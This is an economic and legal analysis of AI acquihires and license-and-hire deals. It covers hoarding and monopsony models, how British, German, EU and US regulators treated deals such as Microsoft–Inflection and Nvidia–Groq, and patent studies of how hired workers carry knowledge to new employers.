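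AI startups also have more to sell than the companies Coyle and Polsky had in mind, whose projects and assets hardly interested the buyer. Intellectual property may have mattered even in those earlier deals. Sawicki examined 63 acquihires from 2011 and 2012 and found that the buyer nearly always got patent rights along with the engineers, which it could not have obtained just by hiring people. In a license-and-hire deal, part of the fee pays for the right to use the startup's code, and the startup's board can refuse to grant that right.

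Competition on the Merits adds that a license lets the buyer close the deal quickly and with more certainty, which could be decisive in AI. This helps explain why a company would license rather than buy, but not why it would pay investors so much.

### Keeping a team from a rival

A firm may pay more than a team is worth to it to stop a competitor from getting the team. Suppose a team would add $60 million to the profits of an incumbent (a company already established in a market) and $100 million to those of a rival. If the rival got the team, the incumbent would lose $70 million because customers would switch. The incumbent will therefore pay up to $130 million, the difference between gaining $60 million and losing $70 million. The rival, if it has nothing to lose, will stop at $100 million. The incumbent gets the team for just over $100 million, even though the team would add more profit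 at the rival. It loses about $40 million on the purchase, which is less than the $70 million it would have lost if the rival had bought the team.

Small changes to the numbers can reverse the result (all amounts are in millions of dollars):

| Change to the example | Incumbent's limit | Rival's limit | Who gets the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 100 | Incumbent |
| Incumbent would lose only 30 | 90 | 100 | Rival |
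| Team adds only 20 to the incumbent's profits | 90 | 100 | Rival |
| Rival would lose 20 if the incumbent got the team | 130 | 120 | Incumbent |
| Rival would lose 50 if the incumbent got the team | 130 | 150 | Rival |

With the original values of 60 and 100, the incumbent wins only if its potential loss exceeds the rival's by more than 40.

In *Startup Acquisitions*, Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023) define talent hoarding as employing people who would be more productive elsewhere. They derive the same condition for two companies that bid at the same time. They think the condition is unlikely to hold when the companies sell identical products, and more plausible when each has many loyal customers.

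In the main model, two equally strong companies compete in one market and discover the startup one after the other. The startup sells something unrelated, so neither can be buying it to remove a competitor. Each company is either a good match for the team, able to get more value from it than the startup does, or a bad match that would get less. Only the company itself knows which. The first company makes an offer or passes. If the startup is still independent, the second company can then make an offer. Buyers have all the bargaining power, so they pay only what the startup is worth on its own.

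Suppose that is 80 in the example. The incumbent moves first and is a bad match, so it would pay 80 for a gain of 60 and lose 20 on the deal. If it passes, a well-matched rival may buy the team and cost it 70. Benkert and colleagues show that a badly matched company buys when

chance that the rival is a good match ≥ (price − buyer's own gain) ÷ (loss if a well-matched rival buys)

Here the threshold is 20 ÷ 70, or about 29%. If the startup were worth 95 on its own, the threshold would rise to 50%. It also rises when founders can bargain. If they could demand the whole 20 that a good match would add to the startup's value, the incumbent would have to pay more to buy first, and the threshold would be 40%.

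An acquihire makes the buyer more efficient, and the buyer passes some of the savings on to its customers, but the startup's product disappears. Suppose consumers get a benefit of 100 with no deal, 110 if a good match buys the startup and 90 if a bad match does. If bad matches also buy, consumers lose on average when the chance of a good match is below 50%. But below 29%, bad matches don't buy, so every deal benefits consumers. A ban would therefore help consumers only when the chance is between 29% and 50%. Benkert and colleagues doubt that regulators would know enough to tell when that is the case.

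Hoarding can also make jobs less secure. Benkert and colleagues add a second period in which the economy may enter a downturn and a good match may become a bad one. A company that hired people to keep them from a rival loses its reason to employ them once the rival no longer wants them. Hoarding then leads to more layoffs if the downturn is likely to hurt both companies.

They also argue that companies hoard people but not technology, because a company can license technology to a rival that would make better use of it but cannot sell its employees. This assumes that the extra profit from moving the technology outweighs the harm to the company that gives it up. In the original example, the move would add 40 and cost the incumbent 70, so the incumbent would refuse to license the technology too.

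### Buying out the other employer

Hoarding can explain a high price, but not why shareholders receive so much of it. *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, 2024) offers an explanation based on monopsony, an employer's power to hold down wages when few others compete for its workers.

Their basic model has a startup, one employee and a large company that wants only the employee. She enjoys working at the startup and would need extra pay to give that up. Few other employers could make full use of her skills, and her pay cannot fall below a certain minimum. The large company can either bid for her directly or buy the startup first and then make her an offer.

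Suppose she produces 100 at the startup and 110 at the large company, values working at the startup at 20, and cannot be paid less than 30. In a bidding contest, the startup would pay up to 100 to keep her, so the large company would have to offer 120, which is more than she would produce there. She stays, and the competition raises her pay to 90.

The large company can instead offer the startup's owners 70, the profit they would make by employing her at 30. With no competitor for her, it then pays her 30. It has spent 100 on work worth 110, and the owners are no worse off than without the deal. The employee loses a job she liked and the benefit of two companies competing to hire her. Counting her enjoyment, the startup job was worth 120 in total, so the deal reduces total value by 10.

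In a second version, the large company can threaten to bid for the employee if the owners refuse to sell. Suppose she has no particular preference for working at the startup and would produce 100 there but only 90 at the large company. If the owners refuse, the bidding raises her pay to 90 and cuts their profit to 10, so they may accept an offer of 10. The large company then pays her 30 and the owners 10, and makes 50, although she produces 10 less than she did at the startup.

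Direct hiring can still be cheaper if the buyer needs only a few of the startup's employees, because a purchase means paying for all of them. Direct hiring is also more attractive if the owners can demand a high price for the startup. Owning shares protects employees only if it lets them veto the sale, so a founder with a large stake may gain from a deal that hurts the rest of the staff. In *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power Discussion*, the economist Cestone comments on the model and suggests that firms may also buy teams because exclusive access to skilled people can keep new competitors out of a market or drive out existing ones.

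### The case for letting companies buy teams

Restricting acquihires could leave fewer startups to buy. Suppose a startup needs $10 million and has a 10% chance of being worth $80 million. Its expected return is $8 million, so a sensible investor would refuse. If there is also a 40% chance that the startup fails to take off but a buyer pays enough to return the investors' $10 million, the expected return rises to $12 million. Coyle said in the Carnegie Council interview that founders were already planning for such a sale when they started their companies.

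License-and-hire deals can serve the same purpose if investors share in the money. Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein argue that investors did well out of the Inflection, Character.AI and Scale AI deals (cited in Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues, *Acquihires in the Technology Sector*, 2025). They think that such deals encourage investment less than ordinary acquisitions do, and that more scrutiny could reduce investment further. Investors in Prompt AI, whose staff Apple reportedly hired in 2025, did not get all their money back.

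The argument that acquihires encourage startup funding depends on sellers having some bargaining power. In both basic models the buyer pays only what the startup is worth on its own, so the prospect of a sale gives no one an extra reason to found or fund one. A bidding war would raise the price and encourage investment, even if the winner was hoarding talent. A credible threat to poach the staff would lower the price and discourage investment.

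A team may also be more useful at a larger company. A method that cuts the cost of training models by 10% saves $1 million a year at a startup that spends $10 million on training, and $500 million at a company that spends $5 billion. Gabor Cselle, whose email startup Google bought in 2010, gave Carnegie Council a similar reason for selling, that anything he built for Gmail would reach hundreds of millions of users. This is a good argument for moving a team to a company with a lot of computing power. But several AI companies have that, and the highest bidder may not be the one that would use the team best.

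### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

Benkert and colleagues expect companies to discover startups one at a time when the startups are young and little known. They cite an FTC study of purchases that five large technology companies made between 2010 and 2019 without having to notify antitrust agencies. About 65% cost less than $25 million, and more than half involved fewer than ten employees. By contrast, every large AI laboratory knew who Shazeer and Suleyman were and could have made them an offer. Simultaneous bidding describes their market better, and Benkert and colleagues find hoarding less likely under that kind of bidding.

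Hoarding also disappears when there are many competitors, because each loses little if another gets the team, but it can be more common with three companies than with two. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so the theory does not clearly predict whether they will hoard. A dominant company, as Nvidia would be, is more likely to hoard because it has more to lose. But Groq made competing chips, so Nvidia could have gained from removing a competitor even if it had no interest in hoarding engineers.

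Caminade and colleagues doubt that AI companies, under such pressure to innovate, would buy teams they cannot use well. They also question whether companies in fast-changing industries could keep skilled people who had too little to do. In California, a company can hoard talent only as long as its retention stock persuades people to stay. Pang's reportedly short stay at Meta suggests that even a very large pay package may not keep someone for long.

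The monopsony model fits the best-known researchers poorly. As the model requires, few companies can give them enough computing power, but those few compete hard to hire them. In the Windsurf deal, Google reportedly spent about $30 million on pay for each person it hired, far above any wage floor. For similar reasons, the economist Luis Garicano, whom Caminade and colleagues cite, doubts that these deals hold down the pay of AI stars. Even so, Windsurf's investors received about as much as the staff did. If Google had needed to outbid Windsurf for each engineer, some of that money might have gone to the engineers. Bar-Isaac and his co-authors have since extended their argument to license-and-hire deals in *Anticompetitive Effects of Acquihires* (2025).

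The assumption that buyers can dictate the price fits AI worst, as the Groq price and Google's proposed payment for Mechanize suggest. When sellers have that much bargaining power, hoarding is more expensive and the argument about startup funding is more convincing.

Where hoarding does occur, it slows the spread of AI know-how. The team's knowledge stays at a company that gets less value from it than another would, until the team's members leave.

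## How merger authorities have treated these deals

A competition authority could investigate whether a buyer was hoarding a team or holding down its members' pay, but only if the law lets it treat the deal as a merger. Legislators wrote merger law with company purchases in mind, so the dispute over license-and-hire deals has mostly been about when hiring a team and licensing its technology amounts to buying all or part of a business.

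Whether merger law covers an acquihire depends heavily on the wording of each country's law. The American Clayton Act, as quoted in Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with "acqui-hiring" in the tech sector* (2026), covers a purchase of a company's shares, or of "any part of the assets", that may lessen competition substantially. The British Enterprise Act 2002 requires that two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct, and it defines an enterprise as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business. Because the British test concerns activities rather than property, a team that continues its Inflection work at Microsoft fits it much more easily than the American one.

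### Why Britain called the Inflection deal a merger

*Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), gives the fullest official reasoning. British companies do not have to report mergers, and the CMA staff who watch for unreported deals identified this one themselves. Besides taking the license and the promise not to sue, Microsoft had enlarged a line of credit to Inflection, gained access to computing clusters, and agreed to temporarily lend back some of the engineers it had hired, to support Inflection.

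Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets", an idea from a 2015 Supreme Court ruling on Eurotunnel's purchase of ships from SeaFrance, a bankrupt ferry operator. A workers' cooperative had hired many of the old crew to run the ships. The judges upheld the competition authority's view that Eurotunnel had acquired an enterprise, rather than just what it could have got by buying equipment and hiring staff on the open market.

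Microsoft said its deal with Inflection was of that kind. According to Microsoft, Inflection's employees had resigned and accepted offers individually, no offer depended on how many others accepted, and some people had stayed at Inflection or gone elsewhere. Microsoft said the license only protected the new hires from lawsuits over what they knew. It also said it did not control what became of the business, because Inflection still owned its chatbot, Pi, and could license its technology to anyone.

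The CMA compared the team's work before and after its move to Microsoft. Internal papers from both companies indicated that the former Inflection staff were continuing their consumer AI work at Microsoft. Recruiting on the open market would have brought in engineers, but not a team that had already worked together and had its own projects, priorities and ways of working. In the CMA's view, the employees' separate resignations did not change the economic result, and Inflection had to sign its waiver before Microsoft made any offers.

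The CMA went further than it needed to and said that hiring a team with the right know-how may count as a merger "even without further assets". It reasoned that AI technology soon goes out of date unless people keep developing it, so the developers are the core of such a business. This makes it hard to distinguish a merger from ordinary recruitment. A dozen researchers who leave one laboratory for another also take shared projects and habits with them, although no money passes between the two companies. The CMA did not specify a number of people or share of staff at which recruitment becomes a merger. Microsoft pointed out that AI teams had often moved between companies and predicted that larger teams would do so.

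The CMA also had to show that the deal was big enough to review. Inflection's turnover was below the threshold, so the CMA used an alternative test, which requires the two businesses together to supply at least 25% of some product in the UK and the deal to increase that share. Measured by visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, the combined share was between 60% and 70%. Almost all of this came from ChatGPT, which the CMA counted as Microsoft's because Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi had at most 5% each, so on this measure the CMA could not have reviewed the deal without counting ChatGPT.

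A change in British law in January 2025 made review less dependent on such overlaps. If a company has at least a third of some UK market and more than £350 million in UK turnover, the CMA can now review its purchase of any business with a UK connection, even one that sells something different.

### Why the CMA cleared it

On September 4, 2024, the CMA cleared the deal because Inflection had not been much of a competitor. Its chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth of 14 by web visits, and its visits barely grew between January and April while those of many rivals rose. Inflection had tried to set Pi apart by its emotional intelligence, but competitors did not see this as a serious threat and could copy any feature that users valued. Inflection's plans to sell models to businesses were at an early stage, and no potential customer named a feature that made its models more attractive than those of established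 suppliers.

The web data was poor because it left out app users and covered 14 chatbots that Microsoft had selected. But the CMA's other evidence pointed the same way, and its conclusion about what customers lost when Inflection stopped competing seems right. The CMA did not examine whether Microsoft had kept a rival from hiring the team or gained power over researchers' pay, so the clearance is not evidence against either possibility.

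Non-exclusive terms did not help Microsoft here, although they later helped Google. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA relied heavily on the non-exclusive terms of Google's agreements with Anthropic to find that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic's staff stayed at Anthropic in that partnership.

### Germany and the European Union

Germany's Federal Cartel Office (Bundeskartellamt) had not thought that it could apply merger control to the hiring of staff, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2025). It changed its mind over Inflection, deciding that hiring almost all the employees, together with the agreements on financing and intellectual property, was a de facto takeover (*Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany*, 2024).

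The German Federal Cartel Office still could not review Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Inflection's German turnover was below the usual thresholds. The law firm Clifford Chance (2024) presumed that the office had counted the whole company's turnover, because the team and the agreements made up Inflection's entire competitive potential. In 2017, Germany introduced another threshold for expensive purchases of companies that earn little. It covers deals worth more than €400 million, as this one was, but only if the target has substantial operations in Germany, and Inflection's chatbot Pi had too few German users to meet that condition.

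The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger and was also unable to act. The deal did not meet EU thresholds, so the Commission depended on requests from seven member states to take the case. One came from the Dutch competition authority, ACM, which was concerned that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative new entrant. On September 3, 2024, in a dispute over the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of the cancer-test maker Grail, the EU's highest court ruled that countries cannot refer deals they could not review themselves. The court refused to let the Commission use referrals as a "corrective mechanism" for gaps in merger law, in the words of Wilson Sonsini's *Summary of Key Developments* (2024).

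All seven countries withdrew their requests, and the Commission took no decision, according to its statement as reposted by IEU Monitoring (2024). The Commission still called the agreements "a structural change in the market that amounts to a concentration" (the EU's term for a merger), according to a Reuters report carried by XM. So three authorities agreed that Microsoft had in substance taken over at least part of a business, but only the British one went on to examine the effect on competition.

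The Commission was still encouraging member states to refer acquihires below the EU thresholds in August 2025, according to the outgoing head of its antitrust department. Since the Illumina ruling, only countries with the power to review such deals themselves can refer them. Italy, which can call in small mergers, referred Nvidia's purchase of the Israeli startup Run:ai in October 2024, and the Commission cleared it that December.

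### The American record

The Federal Trade Commission first studied AI partnerships, through which know-how can pass between companies without anyone changing jobs. In January 2024 it used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information without accusing companies of anything, to order Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to describe their partnerships. The staff report of January 2025 covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had gained financial rights and varying rights to be consulted or to receive exclusive terms, while the developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. They warned that such partnerships could affect other companies' access to computing power and engineers, and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical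 information that competitors lacked.

The report did not examine license-and-hire deals. According to press accounts, the FTC looked into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's deal with Adept in the summer of 2024, and the Justice Department looked into Google's deal with Character.AI in 2025. Neither agency challenged any of the deals in court.

FTC leaders began speaking publicly about these deals in January 2026. In his *Keynote Address* (2026) to an antitrust conference in Palo Alto on January 15, Commissioner Mark Meador described hiring people to keep them from rivals as "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor". He also warned against "creative deal structures" for avoiding notification, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026), and said that the agency could examine unreported deals.

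The next day the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Bloomberg Television that his agency was checking whether the deals were an attempt to get around merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). He was more cautious than Meador about the law. In remarks summarized in Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire*, he pointed out that the duty to notify applies to purchases of "assets or stock" and said that no single rule could settle when hiring a team becomes such a purchase. He said the FTC might issue guidance in the coming months.

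On February 4 Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal wrote to both agencies, calling the deals "de facto mergers" and asking the agencies to block or reverse any that broke antitrust law. Remarks by two FTC officials in March suggested that the agency was moving toward a similar view. A senior staff member argued that the deals clearly amounted to buying assets (Koenig 2026, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*). A week later the agency's top antitrust official said that they appeared to have no purpose except to avoid reporting (Koenig 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). By the summer the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division had called them a "red flag", according to Torys.

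The Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia and Groq is the only one known to have gone further. The department opened it shortly after the companies announced their agreement in December 2025 and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The New York Times reported this on September 9, 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Nvidia called the deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed". Stanciuc observed that Nvidia was defending the result without answering whether it chose the structure to avoid scrutiny. She thought the department might seek fines but was unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal.

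The maximum fine for failing to notify was $53,088 a day in January 2026, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). A full year at that rate comes to about $19 million, roughly a thousandth of what Nvidia agreed to pay Groq.

In October the department turned to another Nvidia deal, the $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It wants to know whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Because Nvidia is buying the whole company, the department can assess the effect on competition directly, whereas in the Groq case it first has to establish that Nvidia acquired something the law covers. By early December 2026 neither agency had publicly issued guidance on license-and-hire deals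 or sued over one.

### Avoiding review or ordinary business reasons

The case that these deals exist to avoid merger review rests largely on how little the startup can do afterward. A non-exclusive license leaves the startup free to use its technology and license it to others, so it does not ordinarily count as a purchase of assets. But a startup that has lost its engineers can do little with that freedom, and the hiring company may become the only one able to develop the technology further, much as if it had bought an exclusive license. Nvidia's accounts are consistent with this reading. Under American accounting rules, an organized workforce often makes a collection of assets a business, which is close to the CMA's reasoning about Inflection.

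An FTC rule lets the agency disregard a deal structure that companies adopted to avoid notification, but the agency must then apply the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act to the substance of the deal. If a court decides that the substance is a set of job contracts and a non-exclusive license, the companies had nothing to report, whatever their motive. The FTC would therefore need to prove both that the companies meant to avoid notification and that the deal was in substance an acquisition.

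Defenders of the deals give several other reasons for the structure. *Acquihires and Labor Markets* (McKee and Alhorr, 2026) summarizes an American Bar Association panel held in May 2026. Laura-Lucia Richter, an economist at Google, told the panel that the main reason was speed. A conventional purchase requires lengthy checks on the company as well as regulatory approval. Ryan Quillian, a former FTC official now in private practice, added that the buyer avoids the startup's liabilities and the parts of the business it does not want.

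Speed is only partly a separate reason for these deals, because some of the time saved comes from skipping the waiting period. The rest of the time saved is a real advantage. In the Windsurf case, Google could have lost the team if it had waited a month. The protection from liability is less certain than it looks. In 2024, a mother sued Character.AI and Google over her son's suicide, and a judge declined to dismiss the claims against either company.

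Tax can favor a license. Suppose a startup with $500 million of past losses receives a $600 million license fee. Federal law lets it set those losses against up to 80% of its taxable income, so it pays the 21% rate on only $120 million, which comes to about $25 million. The buyer can deduct the fee over time, as Nvidia can with its goodwill, and eventually saves about $126 million. A young AI company that has spent heavily on computing power may well be in this position. Groq apparently was not and could have owed billions, so tax does not easily explain its deal, which was the largest.

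Ferguson concedes that companies were avoiding review, but says they did it because the Biden administration "was trying to block all deals", a remark quoted in the American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. The Forum, a free-market think tank, supports him with a study in which purchases of startups rose from 2% of the agencies' merger challenges in 2011 to 2019 (five cases) to 15.2% in 2020 to 2023 (14 cases). Those are small numbers, and the second period includes the last year of Trump's first term. Meta's investment in Scale AI and the Windsurf and Groq deals all came after Biden left office, so fear of his officials cannot explain why the practice grew, though it might explain how it began.

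### Whether workers can be assets

According to McKee and Alhorr, the director of the FTC's Bureau of Competition has suggested bringing these deals under the notification rules by treating people as "assets". Quillian objected that the Clayton Act states that labor is not a commodity. He also saw an awkward conflict with the agency's campaign for workers' freedom to change jobs, since a successful challenge to a deal could keep people from joining the employer that offers them the most.

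The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because Congress wrote the passage about labor to protect unions from antitrust suits and did not mention purchases of businesses in it. Courts have also read "assets" broadly. In 1960 a federal judge in New York treated a license to distribute old films to television as an asset, although that license was exclusive.

The closest precedent is the FTC's suit against St. Luke's, an Idaho hospital system, which WilmerHale cites as proof that the agency can challenge a deal that nobody had to report. In 2012 St. Luke's took over the Saltzer Medical Group, whose main value was its doctors. St. Luke's paid for goodwill and signed the doctors to a five-year service agreement. The trial judge ordered it to give up the doctors as well as the assets, and an appeals court upheld the order. Because Saltzer had clearly sold some assets, the judges did not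 have to decide whether taking on the staff alone would have been enough for a merger challenge.

Undoing a deal between AI companies would be harder than undoing one between a hospital and doctors, who can be released from a contract and whose patients still need treatment nearby. A judge cannot order engineers to return to a startup, and after a year they will have mixed its methods with those of their new employer. Fines, or an order that frees the staff from conditions on their stock, would be more practical. If the agencies cannot restore the startup, suing afterward is a poor substitute for reviewing the deal beforehand.

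The conflict with free movement also depends on what the agencies do. Requiring companies to report a $17 billion payment between them does not stop any engineer from resigning, but blocking the hiring would. The American Action Forum argues that the agencies should look for restrictions on the new employees before they conclude that a deal harms anyone. If staff can leave again, it will be hard to show lasting damage. At the panel, Christopher Stanton of Harvard Business School said that people who arrive through acquihires are about 25% more likely to leave each year than people hired directly, which he regarded as evidence against talent hoarding. It does suggest that hoarding often fails, but a company that wanted to break up a rival team would have succeeded even if the team's members later left one at a time.

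Quillian and Stanton both warned that more scrutiny could discourage people from founding startups by making the companies harder to sell. Meador replied to that general argument in a speech on March 23, reported by MLex (2026). He said that if everyone expects dominant companies to buy the successful startups, investors will fund ideas that suit those companies and neglect ones that might displace them. He is less worried about sales to companies in neighboring markets. His argument supports closer scrutiny of Nvidia's deal with Groq, a direct competitor, than of most of the other deals.

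### Proposals to change notification

The agencies could first collect more information. ICLE, a research center that opposes broad new filing duties, recommended in comments on the notification rules that the agencies use targeted tools such as section 6(b) studies before imposing such duties. The American Action Forum makes a similar recommendation for license-and-hire deals and suggests basing any guidance on such a study. A study would show how many of these deals there are, what share of the staff moved, and whether the companies had considered an ordinary purchase. It could easily take a year, as the study of AI partnerships did.

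The Forum also mentions changing the merger notification form. This would not reach these deals, because only companies that already have to notify fill it in, but it could make those companies list earlier license-and-hire deals. The agencies also have less freedom to change the form than they did, because a federal court in Texas struck down a longer version as arbitrary and capricious a year after it took effect in February 2025.

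A rule could avoid the argument over whether employees are assets by basing notification on the payment. For example, companies might have to notify the agencies if one pays the other more than the filing threshold for a license or a promise not to sue and hires a large part of its staff within a few months. The license would be the asset, and the hiring would show that it was more than an ordinary license. The rule would not cover ordinary recruitment because the old employer receives nothing. The agencies would still have to persuade a court that a non-exclusive license can be an asset under the Act, and companies could try to avoid the rule by hiring in stages.

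European proposals focus on deals below the thresholds. The Bundeskartellamt's president, Andreas Mundt, would like Germany to lower its €400 million threshold to €300 million and to count a company's potential business in Germany as well as its current business, according to the law firm Noerr. The second change would matter more for AI startups, which can be worth billions before they have many users in any one country. Noerr worries that this change would make the rules less predictable. The Dutch authority has asked for the power to call in small deals, according to Digital Policy Alert.

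The EU already requires the large platforms it designates as gatekeepers to tell the Commission about planned mergers in the digital sector, whatever their size. The panel understood this to cover acquihires. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta are gatekeepers, but Nvidia was not one when it made its deal with Groq. Once notified, the Commission can encourage a member state to refer a deal, but the notice does not give the Commission the power to block it.

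### Merger law as a safety tool

No authority asked whether Microsoft would protect Inflection's know-how or test its models as carefully as Inflection had. The legal test is harm to competition, so agencies could be right under the law to approve a deal that gave a dangerous method to a careless company, if enough competitors remained. For the same reason, they could lawfully block a deal that would improve safety.

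Merger authorities treat quality and innovation as part of competition, along with price, so safety could count if customers care about it. If an AI company had won customers because it tested its models thoroughly, and a less careful competitor hired its whole team, an authority could argue that customers had lost quality. But it would need evidence that customers chose the company for its testing. The CMA accepted that Pi was unusually strong in emotional intelligence, but noted that nobody had an objective way to measure this and found that it put little pressure on competitors. An authority could easily reach the same conclusion about a laboratory known mainly for its caution, especially since most of the people an accident would harm are not the laboratory's customers.

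Merger conditions can bring wider benefits, as long as they address a competition problem. When the European Commission approved Google's purchase of the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit in 2020, it required Google to keep European users' health data separate from its advertising business for ten years. The Commission did this to protect competing advertisers, but it also helped users' privacy. An authority could have required Meta to keep Scale AI's staff and files on other laboratories' projects separate from its own research, which would have protected both competition and those laboratories' secrets. A requirement to test models for dangerous abilities before release would not address a competition problem, so the company could challenge it in court.

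In other cases the aims conflict. Authorities usually remedy too little competition by spreading know-how to more companies, for instance by making the buyer license its technology. That works against limiting how many organizations have a dangerous method. Europe's top antitrust official has argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. That is plausible for risks that customers notice and punish, but less so for risks a company takes to release a model before its rivals.

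Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together. As the title indicates, the administration suspects them of trying to keep out competitors. Ferguson has doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and the exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The companies have reason to seek an exemption from Congress rather than rely on the courts, because judges may not excuse a restraint on the ground that competition itself is harmful. The Supreme Court applied that rule in 1978 when it rejected an engineers' association's defense that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings.

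Investment screening laws give governments better tools than merger law for controlling the transfer of AI know-how on security grounds. Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers algorithms, source code and trade secrets as well as companies, so ministers could review even a license if the technology had a connection to the UK. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews only deals with foreign buyers, so it could not have reviewed the deal between Nvidia and Groq, which are both Californian.

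## Statistical studies of what hired workers carry with them

A single deal is poor evidence of how much know-how a hired team brought, because nobody knows what the buyer would have achieved without it. Statistical studies instead compare many people who changed jobs with similar people who stayed, or inventors in a state that changed its law with inventors elsewhere. The older studies rely mostly on patents. A patent lists its inventors, usually their employer, and the earlier inventions it cites, so researchers can follow people and ideas from one company to another.

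### The recruit and her new colleagues

*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) tracked engineers who left American companies for foreign ones. These engineers drew on their former employers' inventions more often than colleagues who had never worked there. Song and colleagues found that knowledge was more likely to reach the new employer if the company had not settled into a narrow line of research, if the recruit's expertise was far from its own, and if she worked outside its main technologies. An AI laboratory that hires from a close competitor mostly doesn't meet these conditions. Meta came closer in 2025, when it lacked a competitive reasoning model and hired from OpenAI.

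Comparing recruits with other inventors can mislead, because companies choose whom to hire. According to *Markets for Inventors*, a study of inventors at IBM, the quality of an inventor's work helped determine whether another company hired her away. A company might have increasingly used a good inventor's ideas even without hiring her.

To reduce this problem, Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, compared citations to the same patents before and after the inventor moved. They took 3,976 patents, each with a single inventor who had applied for it between 1981 and 1990, before changing employers. They paired each with a patent from the same year and technical field whose inventor had not moved, and counted how often the hiring company cited each patent. The table gives the average number of citations per patent per year.

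| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit's patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 |
| Comparison patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 |

The numbers are tiny because any given company rarely cites any given patent. The gap between the two groups was 0.0335 after the move, but it was already 0.0089 before, so only the difference, 0.0246, can plausibly be due to the hiring. Singh and Agrawal's preferred estimate, which also allows for fixed differences between individual patents, is slightly higher and amounts to a 202% increase in the company's use of the recruit's earlier inventions. *Recruiting for Ideas*, the version published in 2011, reports a 219% increase.

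Much of this increase came from the recruit citing herself. In a more closely matched set of 2,543 pairs, she accounted for about 46% of it, her previous co-inventors for about 22%, and everyone else at the company for 32%. She still accounted for more than a third of the citations eight years later, although Singh and Agrawal had expected her share to fall quickly as colleagues learned from her.

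These results suggest that a company gains more from a recruit's continued work than from absorbing her knowledge. They also help explain why buyers want whole teams, and why a laboratory loses much of what it paid for when a recruit leaves within a year. They apply less well to a secret that someone can explain in an afternoon. The patents were public, so anyone at the hiring company could have read them, but a recruit who reveals an unpublished training recipe gives her colleagues something they could not have looked up.

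Citations are an imperfect record of learning. Patent examiners add some of them, and a recruit's warning about a failed experiment leaves none. Singh and Agrawal also had to use the dates of each inventor's patents to estimate when she moved. A company might have hired an inventor because it was entering her field, in which case it would have used her ideas more even without hiring her. That explanation is less likely because, in the closely matched set, the company's citations to her work did not rise in the two years before the move.

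Hiring can also carry knowledge back to the company that lost the employee. According to *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, semiconductor companies that lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the companies that hired those employees, presumably because former colleagues kept in touch. If AI researchers also keep in touch, counting how many people each laboratory gains and loses will not show which one gained more know-how.

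### What happened when Michigan began enforcing non-competes

Companies in states that enforce non-competes may differ from those elsewhere in many ways, so comparing states does little to isolate the law's effect. Michigan offers better evidence because it seems to have changed its law by accident. A 1905 state statute had made non-competes void. In March 1985 the legislature repealed it as part of a general antitrust reform, and more than twenty pages of legislative analysis did not mention non-competes as a motive. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) reports that two Michigan labor lawyers said they knew of nobody who had intended the change.

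In a 2008 draft, Marx and colleagues used patents to trace 98,468 inventors who had worked in Michigan or in one of ten other states that did not enforce non-competes, including California. They estimated that the rate at which Michigan inventors changed employers fell by 19.8% relative to the other states. That estimate excludes inventors at car companies, since that industry's ups and downs might also have affected job changes in Michigan.

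The effect was stronger for people whose skills had few other uses. The researchers measured how far an inventor built on her own employer's patents and how narrow her technical field was. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure was associated with a further fall of 11% to 12% in the rate of job changes. The published version, *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, also found a larger effect on both groups. A programmer with general skills can take a job in an unrelated industry without breaching a non-compete, but most employers who want a specialist in speech recognition are competitors of her current one. The same would be true of someone who trains very large language models.

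For some years after 1985, Michigan inventors moved about as often as before, while inventors in the comparison states moved more and more often. Part of the gap could therefore come from whatever was speeding up job changes in places like California. The method also misses anyone who did not patent both before and after a move, including an engineer who waited a year for a non-compete to expire and then invented nothing in the next job.

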